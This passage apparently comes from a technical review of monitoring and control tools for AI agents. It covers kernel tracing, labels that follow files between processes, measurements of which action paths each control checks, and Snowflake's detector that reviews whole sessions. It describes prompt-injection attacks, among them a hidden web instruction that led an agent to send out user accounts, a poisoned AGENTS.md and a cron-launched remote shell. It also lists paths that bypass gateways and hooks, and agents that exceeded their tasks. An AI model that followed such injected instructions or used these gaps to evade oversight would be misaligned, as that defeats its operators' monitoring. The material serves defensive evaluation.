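The paper bases its claim of less than 3% on the average of 2.9%, although two of the three tasks exceeded 3%. It doesn't report how much the results varied between runs. A model's response time varies from one request to the next, so with only three runs, some of the 1.1 seconds in the coding task may not come from the probes.

A second group (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement in *AgentLoupe*, running similar tasks five times each on a different machine. They measured overheads of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% for AgentSight. The average is again 2.9%, but the highest overhead now came from understanding a repository instead of writing code. An overhead of a few per cent therefore seems reliable, but the figures for single tasks do not. Both sets of figures measure how much longer the agent took and exclude the charges for the second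 model, which AgentSight runs separately from the agent's work.

### One attack, detected once

For the security test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a C program. The agent followed the program's README file to a web page with a hidden instruction, which presented a harmful command as part of the build. The agent followed the instruction, read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server.

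AgentSight recorded the sequence from the web page visit to the transfer, and its engine merged 521 events into 37. The second model output a high attack score for the session, with the explanation that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal. The merging is also useful by itself, because an analyst can read 37 entries in a few minutes.

The test shows that the parts of AgentSight can work together on an attack, but a single test is very little evidence of how often they would. A detector that catches only 5% of attacks would still pass one test in twenty, so AgentSight's detection rate could be that low. Catching 59 varied attacks out of 59 would be reasonable evidence for a rate above 95%.

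The case also doesn't show how often the detector raises false alarms, because nobody ran it on harmless sessions. To show with 95% confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of such sessions, the researchers would need to run it on about 300 of them without a single alert.

The kernel records may also have been unnecessary in this case. The agent ran the harmful command itself, so a harness that logged tool arguments would probably have recorded it, and a model reviewer might have noticed the problem from the trace alone. A better test of AgentSight's design would hide the transfer inside a script, as in the scanned-invoice example, and give one reviewer only the trace and another the joined record.

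Two other cases involved faults rather than attacks. In one, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model detected the loop. In the other, AgentSight monitored six coding agents working on one project and showed that they were delaying each other by locking the same files. The record of that session still held 3,153 events after merging, far too many for a person to read for every session.

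### Agent-Warden: following files between processes

AgentSight's filter keeps only the agent's descendants. If the agent writes a file and an unrelated program reads it a minute later, that program is outside the tree, and so is everything it does with the contents. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, address this by putting a mark on processes and files. The agent starts with the mark, which then spreads by four rules:

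- A new process inherits the mark from the process that started it.
- A file receives the mark when a marked process writes to it, and keeps it if someone renames the file.
- A process receives the mark when it reads a marked file.
- When a marked process ends, its parent receives the mark.

The paper expresses the rules in Boolean algebra. Each process and file has a value of 1 if marked and 0 if not. When an event can carry influence from *x* to *y*, the new value of *y* is "*y* or *x*", and all other values stay the same. A value can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Agent-Warden applies the rules only after an operation succeeds, so a refused attempt to read a file does not spread the mark.

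In the main test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an independent monitoring script then started a program that read it. Langfuse, an application tracing tool, recorded the agent's own steps but nothing linking them to the program that read the file. Cui and colleagues ran the test 30 times for each combination of two processor types and two ways of storing the marks, and Agent-Warden rebuilt the whole expected chain in all 120 runs.

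Every run used the same prepared sequence, so the result shows that the rules work consistently but not that Agent-Warden would find an unfamiliar attack. Agent-Warden is not designed to judge whether activity is an attack. Because it has no access to prompts, it can trace a file to an agent but not to the request that led to it.

To measure AgentSight's overhead, the researchers repeated a cycle of starting processes and handling files 1,000 times per run. The work took 3.5% longer on the ARM machine with either storage method. On the faster x86 machine, it took 0.2% longer with one method and 1.1% longer with the other, which is less than the usual variation between runs.

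The fourth rule exists because agents often use short-lived helper processes, but it can spread the mark too widely. A parent may receive the mark without using anything the child produced. If the parent has already ended, Linux assigns the child to another process, which may be `systemd`, the program that starts most services on a Linux machine. Cui and colleagues mention that the mark may then go to the wrong process. If `systemd` received the mark, every service it started afterwards would inherit it under their first rule, and the record would attribute much of the machine's activity to the agent.

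Agent-Warden keeps its marks in memory, so a restart also erases them, and the kernel may discard a file's mark when memory runs short. The prototype does not cover pipes, network connections, files mapped into memory, or `io_uring`, a newer Linux interface for reading and writing.

### AgentLoupe: keeping the link to the prompt

AgentLoupe combines marks on files with AgentSight's reading of model traffic. When it detects a new prompt, it gives the prompt a numeric chain ID and attaches the ID to the thread that sent the prompt. The ID then passes to new processes, to files they write, to processes that open or run those files, and through network sockets. Each recorded event carries a chain ID, so an investigator can search for everything that followed from one prompt without relying on a time window.

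Bao and colleagues tested this with cron, the Linux service that runs jobs on a schedule. An agent wrote a script and added an hourly job to run it. An hour later, after the agent had exited, cron started the script, which opened a connection that let someone else control a shell on the machine. Cron was never a descendant of the agent, and the delay was thousands of times longer than AgentSight's window.

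AgentLoupe kept the link because the label was on the script. When cron ran the script, the new process inherited the label and passed it to the connection. The record held 165 entries from five exchanges with the model. A language model given the record reported the scheduled job and the remote shell as two threats, with a confidence of 0.95. The connection stayed within the test machine.

In the other case, one session added a harmful instruction to `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for guidance about a project. A later session read the file and ran a command that the user had not requested. AgentLoupe linked the sessions through the file but kept them in separate chains, because each new prompt starts its own chain with a reference to the older one. Otherwise, a single widely read file could eventually join months of unrelated work into one chain.

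Passing the labels on adds more overhead than AgentSight's matching does. The table shows all the overheads Bao and colleagues measured, including that of a version of AgentLoupe that reads traffic and system calls but does not pass labels on.

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without passing labels on | Full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
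| Compiling | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The overhead of labels is clearest in compilation, which creates many processes and files but needs few model calls. Nearly all of the extra time came from passing labels between those processes and files. A busy build server would slow down more than an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model.

Bao and colleagues say they have not measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread. A process receives a label when it opens a file, even if it reads nothing, whereas Agent-Warden applies the label only after a successful read. AgentLoupe also recognises prompts by keywords from OpenAI's and Anthropic's message formats, so a model with a different format would probably need new keywords.

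The paper concludes that AgentSight could not have linked the events in either case. This follows from AgentSight's published design, but the paper leaves a direct comparison on such cases to future work. AgentLoupe was tested on two prepared cases and no harmless ones, so its error rates are as uncertain as AgentSight's.

### Where the customer cannot reach the kernel

These tools are easiest to run on a Linux machine that the company controls. According to the *AgentSight* documentation from its developer, eunomia-bpf, the probes need root, the highest level of access on the machine. Many cloud services do not give customers root access to the host.

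AWS Fargate, for example, runs containers on servers that AWS manages. According to AWS's *Fargate security considerations for Amazon ECS*, Fargate doesn't allow privileged containers or access to the underlying host. Datadog's *Setting up Workload Protection on AWS Fargate* explains that Datadog's sensor cannot use eBPF there for this reason. The sensor instead uses `ptrace`, an older Linux facility that lets one process observe another, and the customer has to change the application's start command so that the sensor launches the application.

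AWS can do more on Fargate than its customers can. Its GuardDuty service can add a sensor to each task, and AWS lists eBPF among the kernel features the sensor supports. AWS's *Deploying the security agent to Amazon ECS on Fargate* notes that a task still runs if the sensor fails to launch, and that GuardDuty cannot add one to a task that has already started. A security team should therefore compare the list of running tasks with the list of those that have a working sensor.

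A company that hosts agents on AgentCore may not be able to load its own kernel probes there. By default, each session runs in its own small virtual machine, which AWS destroys when the session ends. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* makes AWS responsible for maintaining the kernel and directs customers to API, command and network logs for auditing.

AgentCore can also run agents on virtual machines in the customer's account. According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, the customer can inspect these machines and apply its own controls. They are therefore a better place to try a tool like AgentSight. However, several agents may share one machine and its files without a security boundary between them. A harmful agent could change a file that another agent reads, and the monitoring would need to mark files as well as track process trees to show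 the connection.

Sandboxes can hide activity even from a sensor with full access to the host. gVisor, an open-source sandbox, implements the Linux system-call interface itself and never passes a program's system calls through to the host. Processes inside the sandbox do not appear in the host's process list, so a host sensor would miss them. According to gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring*, the sandbox can send its own records of system calls to a separate monitoring process, which can serve many sandboxes.

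### Work on other machines

The kernel records only what happens on its own machine. If the invoice agent sends mail through a remote tool server, the local record shows a connection to that server but not what the server did. Web search and code execution on Anthropic's servers start no local processes.

This layer may add little for the ordinary invoice agent, which reads files, queries orders and sends mail through libraries inside the harness, without starting any commands. The kernel would record three connections to familiar addresses, whether the mail went to the purchasing manager or to a stranger. Kernel monitoring is much more valuable for coding agents and others that run scripts.

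The labels in AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden do not follow a file to another machine. If an agent saves a script to S3 and a program on another machine downloads it an hour later, the second machine's kernel has no label for the file. The company would have to use CloudTrail's records of the write and the read to connect the download to the agent.

### Decrypted text and a privileged sensor

AgentSight reads traffic before it is encrypted and after it is decrypted, so it collects every prompt and reply, including any customer data in them. It can also capture request headers, which often contain the key the agent uses to call its model. eunomia-bpf tells users to treat the logs and databases as sensitive. By default, the `record` command saves them in the current folder, which may be the agent's working folder. A company should send them to a separate store the agent cannot reach.

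To read the traffic, AgentSight also has to find the right encryption library. Claude Code and programs built on Node.js contain their own copies, which AgentSight has to locate inside the program file. It cannot read the code editor Cursor's model traffic through eBPF, so it uses Cursor's session files instead. Cursor writes those files itself, so the record is no longer independent of the software being monitored.

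Zheng and colleagues call their data collection points "tamper-proof". Cui and colleagues are more careful. They assume that the kernel and the program that loads the probes are trustworthy and that the attacker has no kernel privileges. An agent running as root could break that assumption.

### Noise from other processes

A busy server runs backups, updates and health checks beside its agents. AgentSight uses the process tree to filter out most of this activity, but this works only if it has identified the agent correctly. Hernández and Lo Prete found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI each appear differently in the process list. Gemini CLI runs under Node.js, as many other applications do, so the program name alone is not enough to identify it.

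The researchers' rules look for a few specific events instead of judging the agent's purpose. They raise alerts when an agent reads sensitive files, when another program opens the folder that holds an agent's keys, or when someone starts an agent with its safety controls turned off. Another rule reports new agent installations. These rules don't need decrypted prompts or a second model. However, the researchers give no false-alarm rates, and a developer may have a good reason for any of these actions.

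The problem is harder on a server that handles many users. If one harness process serves 40 clerks at once, all 40 tasks have the same ancestor, and several model replies may arrive within the same half-second. AgentLoupe's labels could also get mixed up if the harness handles several conversations on one thread. Running each task in its own process would keep the records apart but use more memory. The harness could also write its task ID and process ID to the trace each time it starts a command, so investigators could link the trace directly to the kernel's record.

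## guardscope: measuring which actions each control can see

Kernel monitoring can record actions that a tool gateway misses, while a gateway can read requests that the kernel handles only as data on a connection. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measures these differences among runtime controls, which are programs that examine an agent's actions as it works and can usually refuse them. A control can examine only the actions that pass the point where it sits. For example, a gateway in front of the invoice agent's mail tool server cannot stop the script `read_scan.sh` from uploading a scanned invoice to an outside address, because the upload does not pass through the gateway.

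### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, in nine families.

| Family | Paths | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness process | 2 | Tools that work only in memory; file or network operations by the harness's own code |
| Started programs | 2 | Programs that finish within the tool call; programs that keep running after it |
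| Network connections | 2 | Direct connections; traffic through another program on the same machine |
| Remote tool servers | 1 | Tool calls over HTTP, the protocol of the web |
| Local tool servers | 2 | Tool calls to a server program on the same machine |
| Nested tool calls | 1 | A tool that itself calls a tool server |
| Delegation | 1 | Work handed to another agent |
| Deferred work | 1 | Tasks handed to a scheduler or similar service |
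| Outside tool calls | 3 | Actions taken directly from the model's text; other MCP requests; requests from a tool server to the harness |

Guardscope then considers eight control placements, from no control to one in the kernel. For each path and placement, it works out from the design whether the control would check the action. Some answers depend on the set-up. For example, a gateway checks a nested tool call only if the tool sends that call through the gateway.

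| Placement | Paths checked | Paths that depend on set-up | What the control can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | 3 | Content and headers of requests that pass through it |
| Gateway, with other network access blocked | 1 | 4 | As above |
| Gateway that also covers local tool servers, with other network access blocked | 3 | 4 | As above |
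| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | 1 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Permission checks plus a gateway for HTTP tool servers | 5 | 1 | Both kinds of information |
| Policy engine in the agent's process | 5 | 1 | Values of the arguments |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 1 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* gives an example of a gateway that covers local tool servers. The specification requires those servers to run in containers, and the gateway makes them available to the agent over HTTP.

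The gateway, harness and in-process placements all miss the same five paths: direct operations by the harness's code, traffic through another local program, deferred tasks, programs that outlast their tool call, and requests from a tool server to the harness. The kernel placement misses only tools that work in memory, because they have no outside effect for it to record. It covers deferred tasks only if it monitors the program that eventually runs them.

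Adding a gateway to the harness's permission checks leaves the total at five, because the harness already checks HTTP tool calls. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls below the kernel adds information but not coverage. This is true of the five unchecked paths but too strong as a general rule. They find that a gateway may check nested tool calls and other MCP requests, but they mark both as unchecked when the gateway is combined with permission checks. A company could also combine permission checks with a firewall that blocks direct connections, which would cover a path that permission checks miss.

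The counts show how many paths a control covers, not how much of an agent's activity it sees. If the invoice agent reads files, queries orders and sends mail through HTTP tool servers, a plain gateway could check almost everything the agent normally does, although the gateway covers one path in 15. For a coding agent that runs scripts all day, the same gateway could miss most of the work. The list of paths came from discussions between the researchers and two AI models, which proposed paths and reviewed each other's proposals. It is a useful checklist but may be missing some paths.

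### Replaying fixed actions

The framework first analyses a control's source code to predict which paths the control can check. It then installs the control in one of the eight placements and runs a fixed set of 15 actions: seven tool calls, two direct network actions, and six actions that write files, start processes or access credentials. These actions cover only four of the 15 paths.

A real harness runs the actions from a script, without a live model. A model might choose different tools in each run, so the researchers would not be able to tell whether a difference came from the control or the model.

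Before the test begins, the framework sends an action that the control's policy must refuse. It continues only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal. Without this step, a control that was still starting up would appear to have poor coverage.

During the test, the control records its own decisions. A separate eBPF sensor named Tracee records what happened on the machine, and the framework compares the two records to give each action one of three main outcomes:

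- *Checked*: the action reached the control, which allowed or refused it. A refusal counts only if Tracee found no sign that the action took effect.
- *Bypassed*: the action took effect without reaching the control. This does not mean that anyone tried to avoid it.
- *Prevented*: a mechanism outside the control's policy, such as a firewall, stopped the action.

The second record is essential because a control's log cannot include actions that never reached the control.

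Tracee does not record which tool call an operation belongs to, and it also records activity from unrelated programs. GuardScope works around this by giving each test action a known target, such as a particular file. In real traffic, the targets aren't known in advance, so a company could use this method to test a deployment but not to measure coverage continuously in daily work.

### Seven actions checked, eight missed

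Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight placements with the Pi agent harness. For the gateway placements they used a module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of controls that companies run themselves. The kernel control was ActPlane, a research system from a group led by Yusheng Zheng, who also led the work on AgentSight.

| Placement | HTTP tool calls | Local tool calls | Direct network actions | File, process and credential actions |
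|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checked | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Gateway, other network access blocked | Checked | Missed | Prevented | Missed |
| Gateway for local servers too, other network access blocked | Checked | Checked | Prevented | Missed |
| Permission checks, with or without a gateway | Checked | Checked | Missed | Missed |
| Policy engine in the agent's process | Checked | Checked | Missed | Missed |
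| ActPlane in the kernel | Missed | Missed | One of two checked | Checked |

With permission checks and a gateway combined, all seven tool calls went through a control, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. ActPlane missed all seven tool calls and one direct network action. It checked the other seven actions, allowing six and refusing one.

Every run used the same 15 actions, and these two results together cover 14 of them. The researchers did not run the two arrangements at the same time, but the figures support their advice to combine harness controls with kernel monitoring.

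The plain gateway gave the same results with a second harness, OpenClaw. The five placements the researchers compared gave the same counts on two processor types. Such repeatability is expected when the actions are fixed and there is no live model. It shows that the test is reliable, but not that about half of an agent's actions in a real company would also go unchecked. A set with 12 tool calls and three file writes would have made the gateway look much better and ActPlane much worse.

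### Which path a process launch belongs to

The results for process launches seem to contradict the derived counts. According to the design analysis, permission checks cover programs that finish within their tool call. But in the runs, neither permission checks, with or without a gateway, nor the policy engine in the agent's process covered process launches.

These process launches probably count as direct operations, in which code inside the harness starts a program and there is no tool call for the permission checks to examine. I infer this because the test's other paths are HTTP tool calls, local tool calls and direct network connections, and it does not cover programs started through an ordinary tool call. The paper does not specify which path the launches belong to.

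When a coding agent's model asks to run a shell command, it normally makes a tool call, and the harness can check the command before running it. The study did not measure this case, so its results do not show that permission checks miss shell commands. However, they suggest that a company cannot rely on those checks for an add-on that starts programs by itself, like the malicious one that Datadog's researchers reproduced.

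The paper's definition of direct operations is also confusing because it gives Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as examples. Claude Code records a permission decision for its tool calls, so a harness can check at least some of these file operations. The result is best read as applying to operations that happen without such a decision.

### An upper limit and the hooks that are installed

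The kernel's 13 paths are an upper limit because a control there can check an operation only where its developers have installed a hook, a point in the kernel at which their code runs.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes hooks for starting and ending processes, for opening, reading, writing and deleting files, and for opening network connections. It states that the system checks "every event delivered to a configured hook", which is a narrower guarantee than checking every action. In guardscope's run, the hooks did not cover one direct network action, a gap that ActPlane's documentation already listed.

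Toyoda and colleagues give the same general reason for the seven missed tool calls, which is that no installed hook covered their channels. A tool call is a message to another program, and a hook that records when a connection opens does not necessarily examine each message sent over it. To identify a message as a tool call, the control would also have to recognise its format.

Guardscope's design analysis has the kernel checking both HTTP and local tool calls, but the only kernel control it tested checked neither. The paper's claim that its runs confirmed the derived results for the tested actions, including those in the kernel, is therefore too generous. The run confirms that the kernel position makes wide coverage possible, but a buyer would need the measured result for the particular product.

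Zheng and colleagues found similar gaps in their own tests. An agent without ActPlane behaved unsafely in 106 of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks in a benchmark. ActPlane stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of those 106. Some of the other 28 involved changes inside a separate service, such as a database. In those cases, a rule for the intended harm existed, but no hook covered how the change occurred. Zheng and colleagues call these "hook-coverage gaps, not policy errors".

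Coverage also depends on software versions. In guardscope's tests, ActPlane failed to load on two versions of the Linux kernel, so the researchers kept the machine on another version that worked. They ran ActPlane in a mode based on tracepoints, which it uses to observe operations and kill a process afterwards. It uses a different type of hook to refuse operations in advance, so the run is weak evidence about that ability. A company that uses a kernel control should repeat the test with a forbidden action after every kernel update, because the update may stop the control from loading and leave actions unchecked.

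### Why wider coverage comes with less meaning

An email that sends supplier prices to a stranger looks the same in the kernel record as a legitimate one. A gateway can check the recipient's address, and the harness can also compare the message with the clerk's request.

If `read_scan.sh` uploads the prices instead, the kernel control is the only one of the three that can record the unfamiliar address. No single placement lets a control see both that address and the clerk's request.

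The ActPlane research gives a rough idea of how many rules need information that the kernel lacks. Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 rules in the instructions for coding agents from 64 software projects. ActPlane could in principle enforce about 45% of them, which concerned commands, file access or network connections. Another 38% depended on file contents, which ActPlane does not inspect, and 17% concerned matters such as how the agent should explain its work. The proportions would differ for an office agent, but a rule such as "do not send prices to the wrong supplier" has the same problem because it depends on what a message contains.

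A kernel control can recover some of an action's meaning by tracking earlier events. ActPlane attaches labels to processes and files and passes them on, much as Agent-Warden does, so it can require an agent to pass its tests after its last edit before committing code. For the invoice agent, a similar rule could stop any process that has read supplier files from connecting to an unfamiliar address. This would block the upload without anyone having to read the invoice, but it would not stop mail sent through the usual server.

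Someone still has to turn a general instruction into exact commands and file names. Nearly three-quarters of the rules about files or system activity required knowledge of the project or the current task. For instance, "Run the tests" does not name a command. ActPlane lets the agent write the exact rule, because the agent has already read the project, but does not let it weaken rules that someone with more authority loaded first.

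When a control refuses an action, it also matters whether it tells the agent why. Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 114 recorded sequences of actions that broke a rule. When ActPlane explained each refusal, the agent went back to following the rule in 86 cases. Without explanations, the agent did so in only 27, although ActPlane detected about as many violations.

Wide coverage is therefore not enough reason to recommend one control over another. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified use placements with narrower coverage, and gateways are the largest group, though many of the classifications relied on documentation alone. A gateway is a reasonable choice for a company mainly concerned with who receives its email, but a poor one for a company whose agents run unfamiliar code.

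### What Microsoft's toolkit covers

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes a policy engine that "intercepts every agent's action before execution". In guardscope's plain gateway run, the toolkit's module checked only HTTP tool calls. Microsoft's claim can hold only for actions that pass through the toolkit.

The module's name, `agent-os-kernel`, could also mislead a buyer. Its page on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, describes it as application-level software running in the agent's process, not in the operating system's kernel. The page recommends containers for true isolation.

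Toyoda and colleagues tested the toolkit only as a gateway. Microsoft says developers can also connect it to the callbacks of several agent frameworks, which could let it check tool calls inside the harness, but the guardscope figures do not show how much that arrangement covers. Toyoda and colleagues also counted actions, not the text that tools return. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for the toolkit, includes scanning of tool responses, which could help against hidden instructions but would not change the guardscope result.

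Microsoft's hosted gateways are separate products. Toyoda and colleagues place the checks in Foundry and Agent 365 in the same category as a plain gateway, but they base this only on documentation. A company should test its own deployment before assuming the coverage is the same.

### Being checked is not the same as being judged correctly

An action counts as checked even if the control wrongly allows it. For example, if the invoice company's rule allows mail to any address, the gateway checks every message but doesn't block any. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists valid but overly permissive policies among the remaining risks. It also mentions differences between an organisation's documented and deployed controls.

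Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that the toolkit allows all actions if nobody has loaded a policy, even though a dashboard may show the agent as "governed". It recommends using a strict mode in production, which refuses any action that a rule does not explicitly allow. Guardscope's first test would reveal a missing policy, because it requires a real refusal before it counts anything.

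The toolkit's log also needs to be read carefully, because it records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action had the intended result. For the invoice agent, an entry marked "allowed" would be evidence that the harness was free to send the email, but an investigator would still need the mail service's log to confirm delivery.

Guardscope does not measure how often controls judge actions correctly. Zheng and colleagues report some figures on this for ActPlane, using 190 recorded sequences of coding work based on 38 rules. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, while three controls that examined only tool calls detected 34% to 40%. Its advantage was largest when the forbidden action happened inside a program the agent had started.

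ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 sequences that followed the rules, usually because a model had written the rule too broadly. Many of these sequences were designed to come close to breaking a rule, so false alarms should be rarer in ordinary work. The developers tested their own system, and a language model judged the outcomes, although people reviewed a sample. The results still show that a control with good coverage can miss a substantial share of violations and interrupt legitimate work.

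Harmful conduct can consist entirely of permitted actions, as in Google's catalogue example. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a customer database and post to Slack. It could post the customer list in a public channel without either action breaking a rule. The agentgateway project (2026), which makes another gateway in the guardscope tests, describes the same problem, in which an agent reads a configuration file, obtains credentials from a database and then contacts an outside address.

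Microsoft says the toolkit does not connect such sequences, although it is developing policies that will. The toolkit can check an action against its rules in under a tenth of a millisecond, partly because it does not have to interpret everything that came before.

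## Snowflake: reviewing whole agent sessions with language models

Unlike Microsoft's toolkit, Snowflake's detector uses language models to read an agent's session in order and evaluate the sequence as a whole. Snowflake plans to offer the detector in Cortex AI Gateway. SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake debuts Cortex AI Gateway to govern and monitor enterprise AI agents* (2026) describes the gateway as a central control layer for agents' access to models, tools and internal systems. Snowflake has published false-alarm counts from its own staff's sessions.

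### Why the order of steps matters

Suppose the clerk asks the invoice agent to check one invoice. The session includes calls to read the invoice, open a list of the prices the company has negotiated with all its suppliers, and email one of those suppliers. Only the order of the calls shows whether the email could have given that supplier its competitors' prices, because the agent could not have included the list before opening it.

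The problem grows with the length of the task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discusses a model that can work alone for hours or days, and argues that a monitor should also assess "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" OpenAI built a monitor that reads this model's sessions as they develop. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

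OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones, but gives no counts. One missed command would have stopped every process the agent was allowed to stop on its machine, but it timed out. The miss would have looked more serious if the command had succeeded.

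### How Snowflake's detector works

Snowflake calls the ordered sequence of an agent's objectives, decisions and actions a "trajectory". The detector reconstructs and judges it in seven steps:

1. It converts messages, tool calls and results from different sources into one common format.
2. It replaces identifying details with aliases and removes sensitive data. A final scan looks for anything left over. If the scan finds something, the detector rejects the session instead of sending part of it to a model.
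3. It splits long sessions into overlapping parts, always cutting between events.
4. A triage stage selects the items that need a closer look.
5. A separate judgement stage examines those items.
6. The detector combines the results from all parts into one finding for the session, with the IDs of the events behind it.
7. A person confirms the finding, marks the activity as authorised or asks for more context, and has to give a reason.

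The overlap in the third step keeps neighbouring events together. Suppose the detector cuts a session into parts of 100 events, each sharing 20 with the next. If the agent opens the price list at event 95 and sends the email at event 105, the part beginning at event 81 contains both. If the agent sends the email at event 300, no part contains both, and each part may look harmless by itself. Snowflake says it preserves surrounding context when it combines the parts, but a connection across hundreds of events is still easier to miss than one within a single part.

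The aliases apply only within one session, so the models can track a person through that session but not across sessions. Someone who copied a confidential catalogue over ten sessions could look like ten different people. Snowflake keeps the real identities outside the text the models receive, so human reviewers can still link the sessions.

A language model sometimes returns an empty or malformed answer. Snowflake's detector records these as failures, so that a fault in the model isn't mistaken for a finding of "no problem", and retries them where it can. A run finishes only when the detector has dealt with all outstanding work.

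### What 610 flagged sessions turned out to be

Snowflake tested this design on a fixed set of internal data and reviewed 610 sessions that the detector had flagged.

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

About 3% of flags (one in 29) were confirmed problems, and the share would rise only to 8% even if all 28 open cases were also confirmed. The 21 confirmed cases included misuse by users and agents that apparently went beyond what the user asked for. Some were blocked attempts, so harmful actions took effect in fewer than 21 sessions.

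Most of the false alarms came from defensive security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks, telemetry analysis and code optimisation. An engineer checking whether a server is exposed may scan it just as an intruder would, and one fixing a failed login may open files that contain credentials and try several permissions. The difference is whether the person is authorised, and the evidence for that may be in a work ticket or testing agreement that the agent never opened. Snowflake found that the technique used and the model's own confidence were "poor substitutes for context".

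The detector also looks mainly for hacking-related misuse, so it raises false alarms when legitimate work resembles hacking. Similarly, a data-theft detector in an accounts department would probably flag legitimate year-end exports.

The review cannot show how many bad sessions the detector missed, because the detector selected all 610 sessions. The table would be the same whether the detector had missed another 21 bad sessions, for a detection rate of 50%, or 2,100, for a rate of 1%. Snowflake also does not say how many sessions the detector scanned to produce the 610 flags, so the share of harmless sessions that it flags is unknown. Snowflake says that the findings are not a measure of accuracy in production.

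### Trials of the two-stage version

In a second post, Snowflake describes a version named Dangerous Agent Activity Detection. A small model screens every session, and a more capable model then assesses the flagged ones with additional context, such as the user's role and the scope of any authorised testing. It covers agents that exceed their task as well as users who misuse them, and it also looks for biological threats and breaches of company policy. Policy breaches matter most for the invoice agent, because they include sending confidential data to someone who should not have it.

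Snowflake first tried this version for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions from staff who test defences by attacking them. The detector initially found risky activity by every participant, but raised no alerts once it had taken their authorised scope into account. This is good evidence that context can remove false alarms. The trial barely tested detection, though, because a detector that excused everything security testers did would also have raised no alerts. A harder trial would include testers who attack a system outside their authorised scope.

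The other trial covered about 12,000 sessions from ordinary engineering staff, and the detector flagged three people. One flag was a real case, in which an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared cloud workspace. The other two people were doing development work that resembled mapping a network. Three flags are too few to show an improvement on the earlier review's 3.4%, since the true share of real cases could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The results are also harder to compare because the trial counted people and the earlier review counted sessions.

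Snowflake then had three reasoning models independently reread every session, including those the detector had passed as harmless, and sent disagreements to people. This addresses the main weakness of the earlier review, but Snowflake does not report how many missed cases the rereading found, so its detection rate is unknown. If all three models overlooked the same problem, they would agree, and no person would check the session.

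The detector now processes about 18,000 internal sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. If each takes ten minutes to review, one analyst would need up to six hours to review a day's flagged sessions.

### Why two stages help when harm is rare

A second model can remove many of the false alarms that a single detector raises when harm is rare. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions, ten of them bad. A screening model catches 99% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A judgement model then reads the flagged sessions. It catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

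| | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 99,990 | |
| Flagged by the screening model | 9.9 | 999.9 | 1% |
| Also flagged by the judgement model | 8.9 | 20.0 | 31% |

The calculation is easiest with odds. Each model multiplies the odds that a flagged session is bad by its detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate:

odds after both models = (10 / 99,990) × (99 / 1) × (90 / 2) ≈ 0.45

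Odds of 0.45 to 1 are a probability of 31%. Reducing false alarms would improve precision more than raising the detection rate would. Halving the screening model's false-alarm rate would double the odds and raise precision to 47%, while raising its detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change precision.

As with Google's staged detector, the second model reads far fewer sessions, here about 1,010, but the company catches 89% of the bad sessions instead of 99%.

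The 31% precision depends on the two models making independent errors. If the screening model wrongly flags a harmless security review, the judgement model may well flag it too. If the judgement model wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless sessions it received instead of 2%, precision would fall to about 4%. Using a larger model on the same text may therefore help less than adding new information, such as the testing agreement that explains why an engineer was scanning a server.

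Accuracy is also a misleading measure when harm is rare, because it counts every correct decision, including ignoring a harmless session. In the example above, a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate. In its first post, Snowflake mentions 98.2% accuracy with fast decision models but doesn't describe the test.

Checking a random sample of unflagged sessions would also reveal little about misses. If a detector missed five of the ten bad sessions, a reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged sessions would have about a 5% chance of finding any of the five. Testers can estimate the miss rate faster by planting sessions with known problems, but only for the kinds of problem they thought of.

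### Comparing the plan with the tools that ran

Some checks can narrow down the sessions before any model reads them. BekchiAI, a platform described by Toruk (2026), in *BekchiAI*, records the tools and web addresses that an agent intends to use and compares the planned tools with those it actually calls. For the invoice agent, a comparison might look like this:

| Set | Tools |
|---|---|
| Planned | `read_file`, `query_orders`, `send_mail` |
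| Executed | `read_file`, `send_mail`, `delete_file` |
| Unplanned | `delete_file` |
| Missing | `query_orders` |

Both differences deserve attention because the agent deleted a file nobody had mentioned and reported on the invoice without looking at the purchase order. The comparison needs only a few lines of code and no model.

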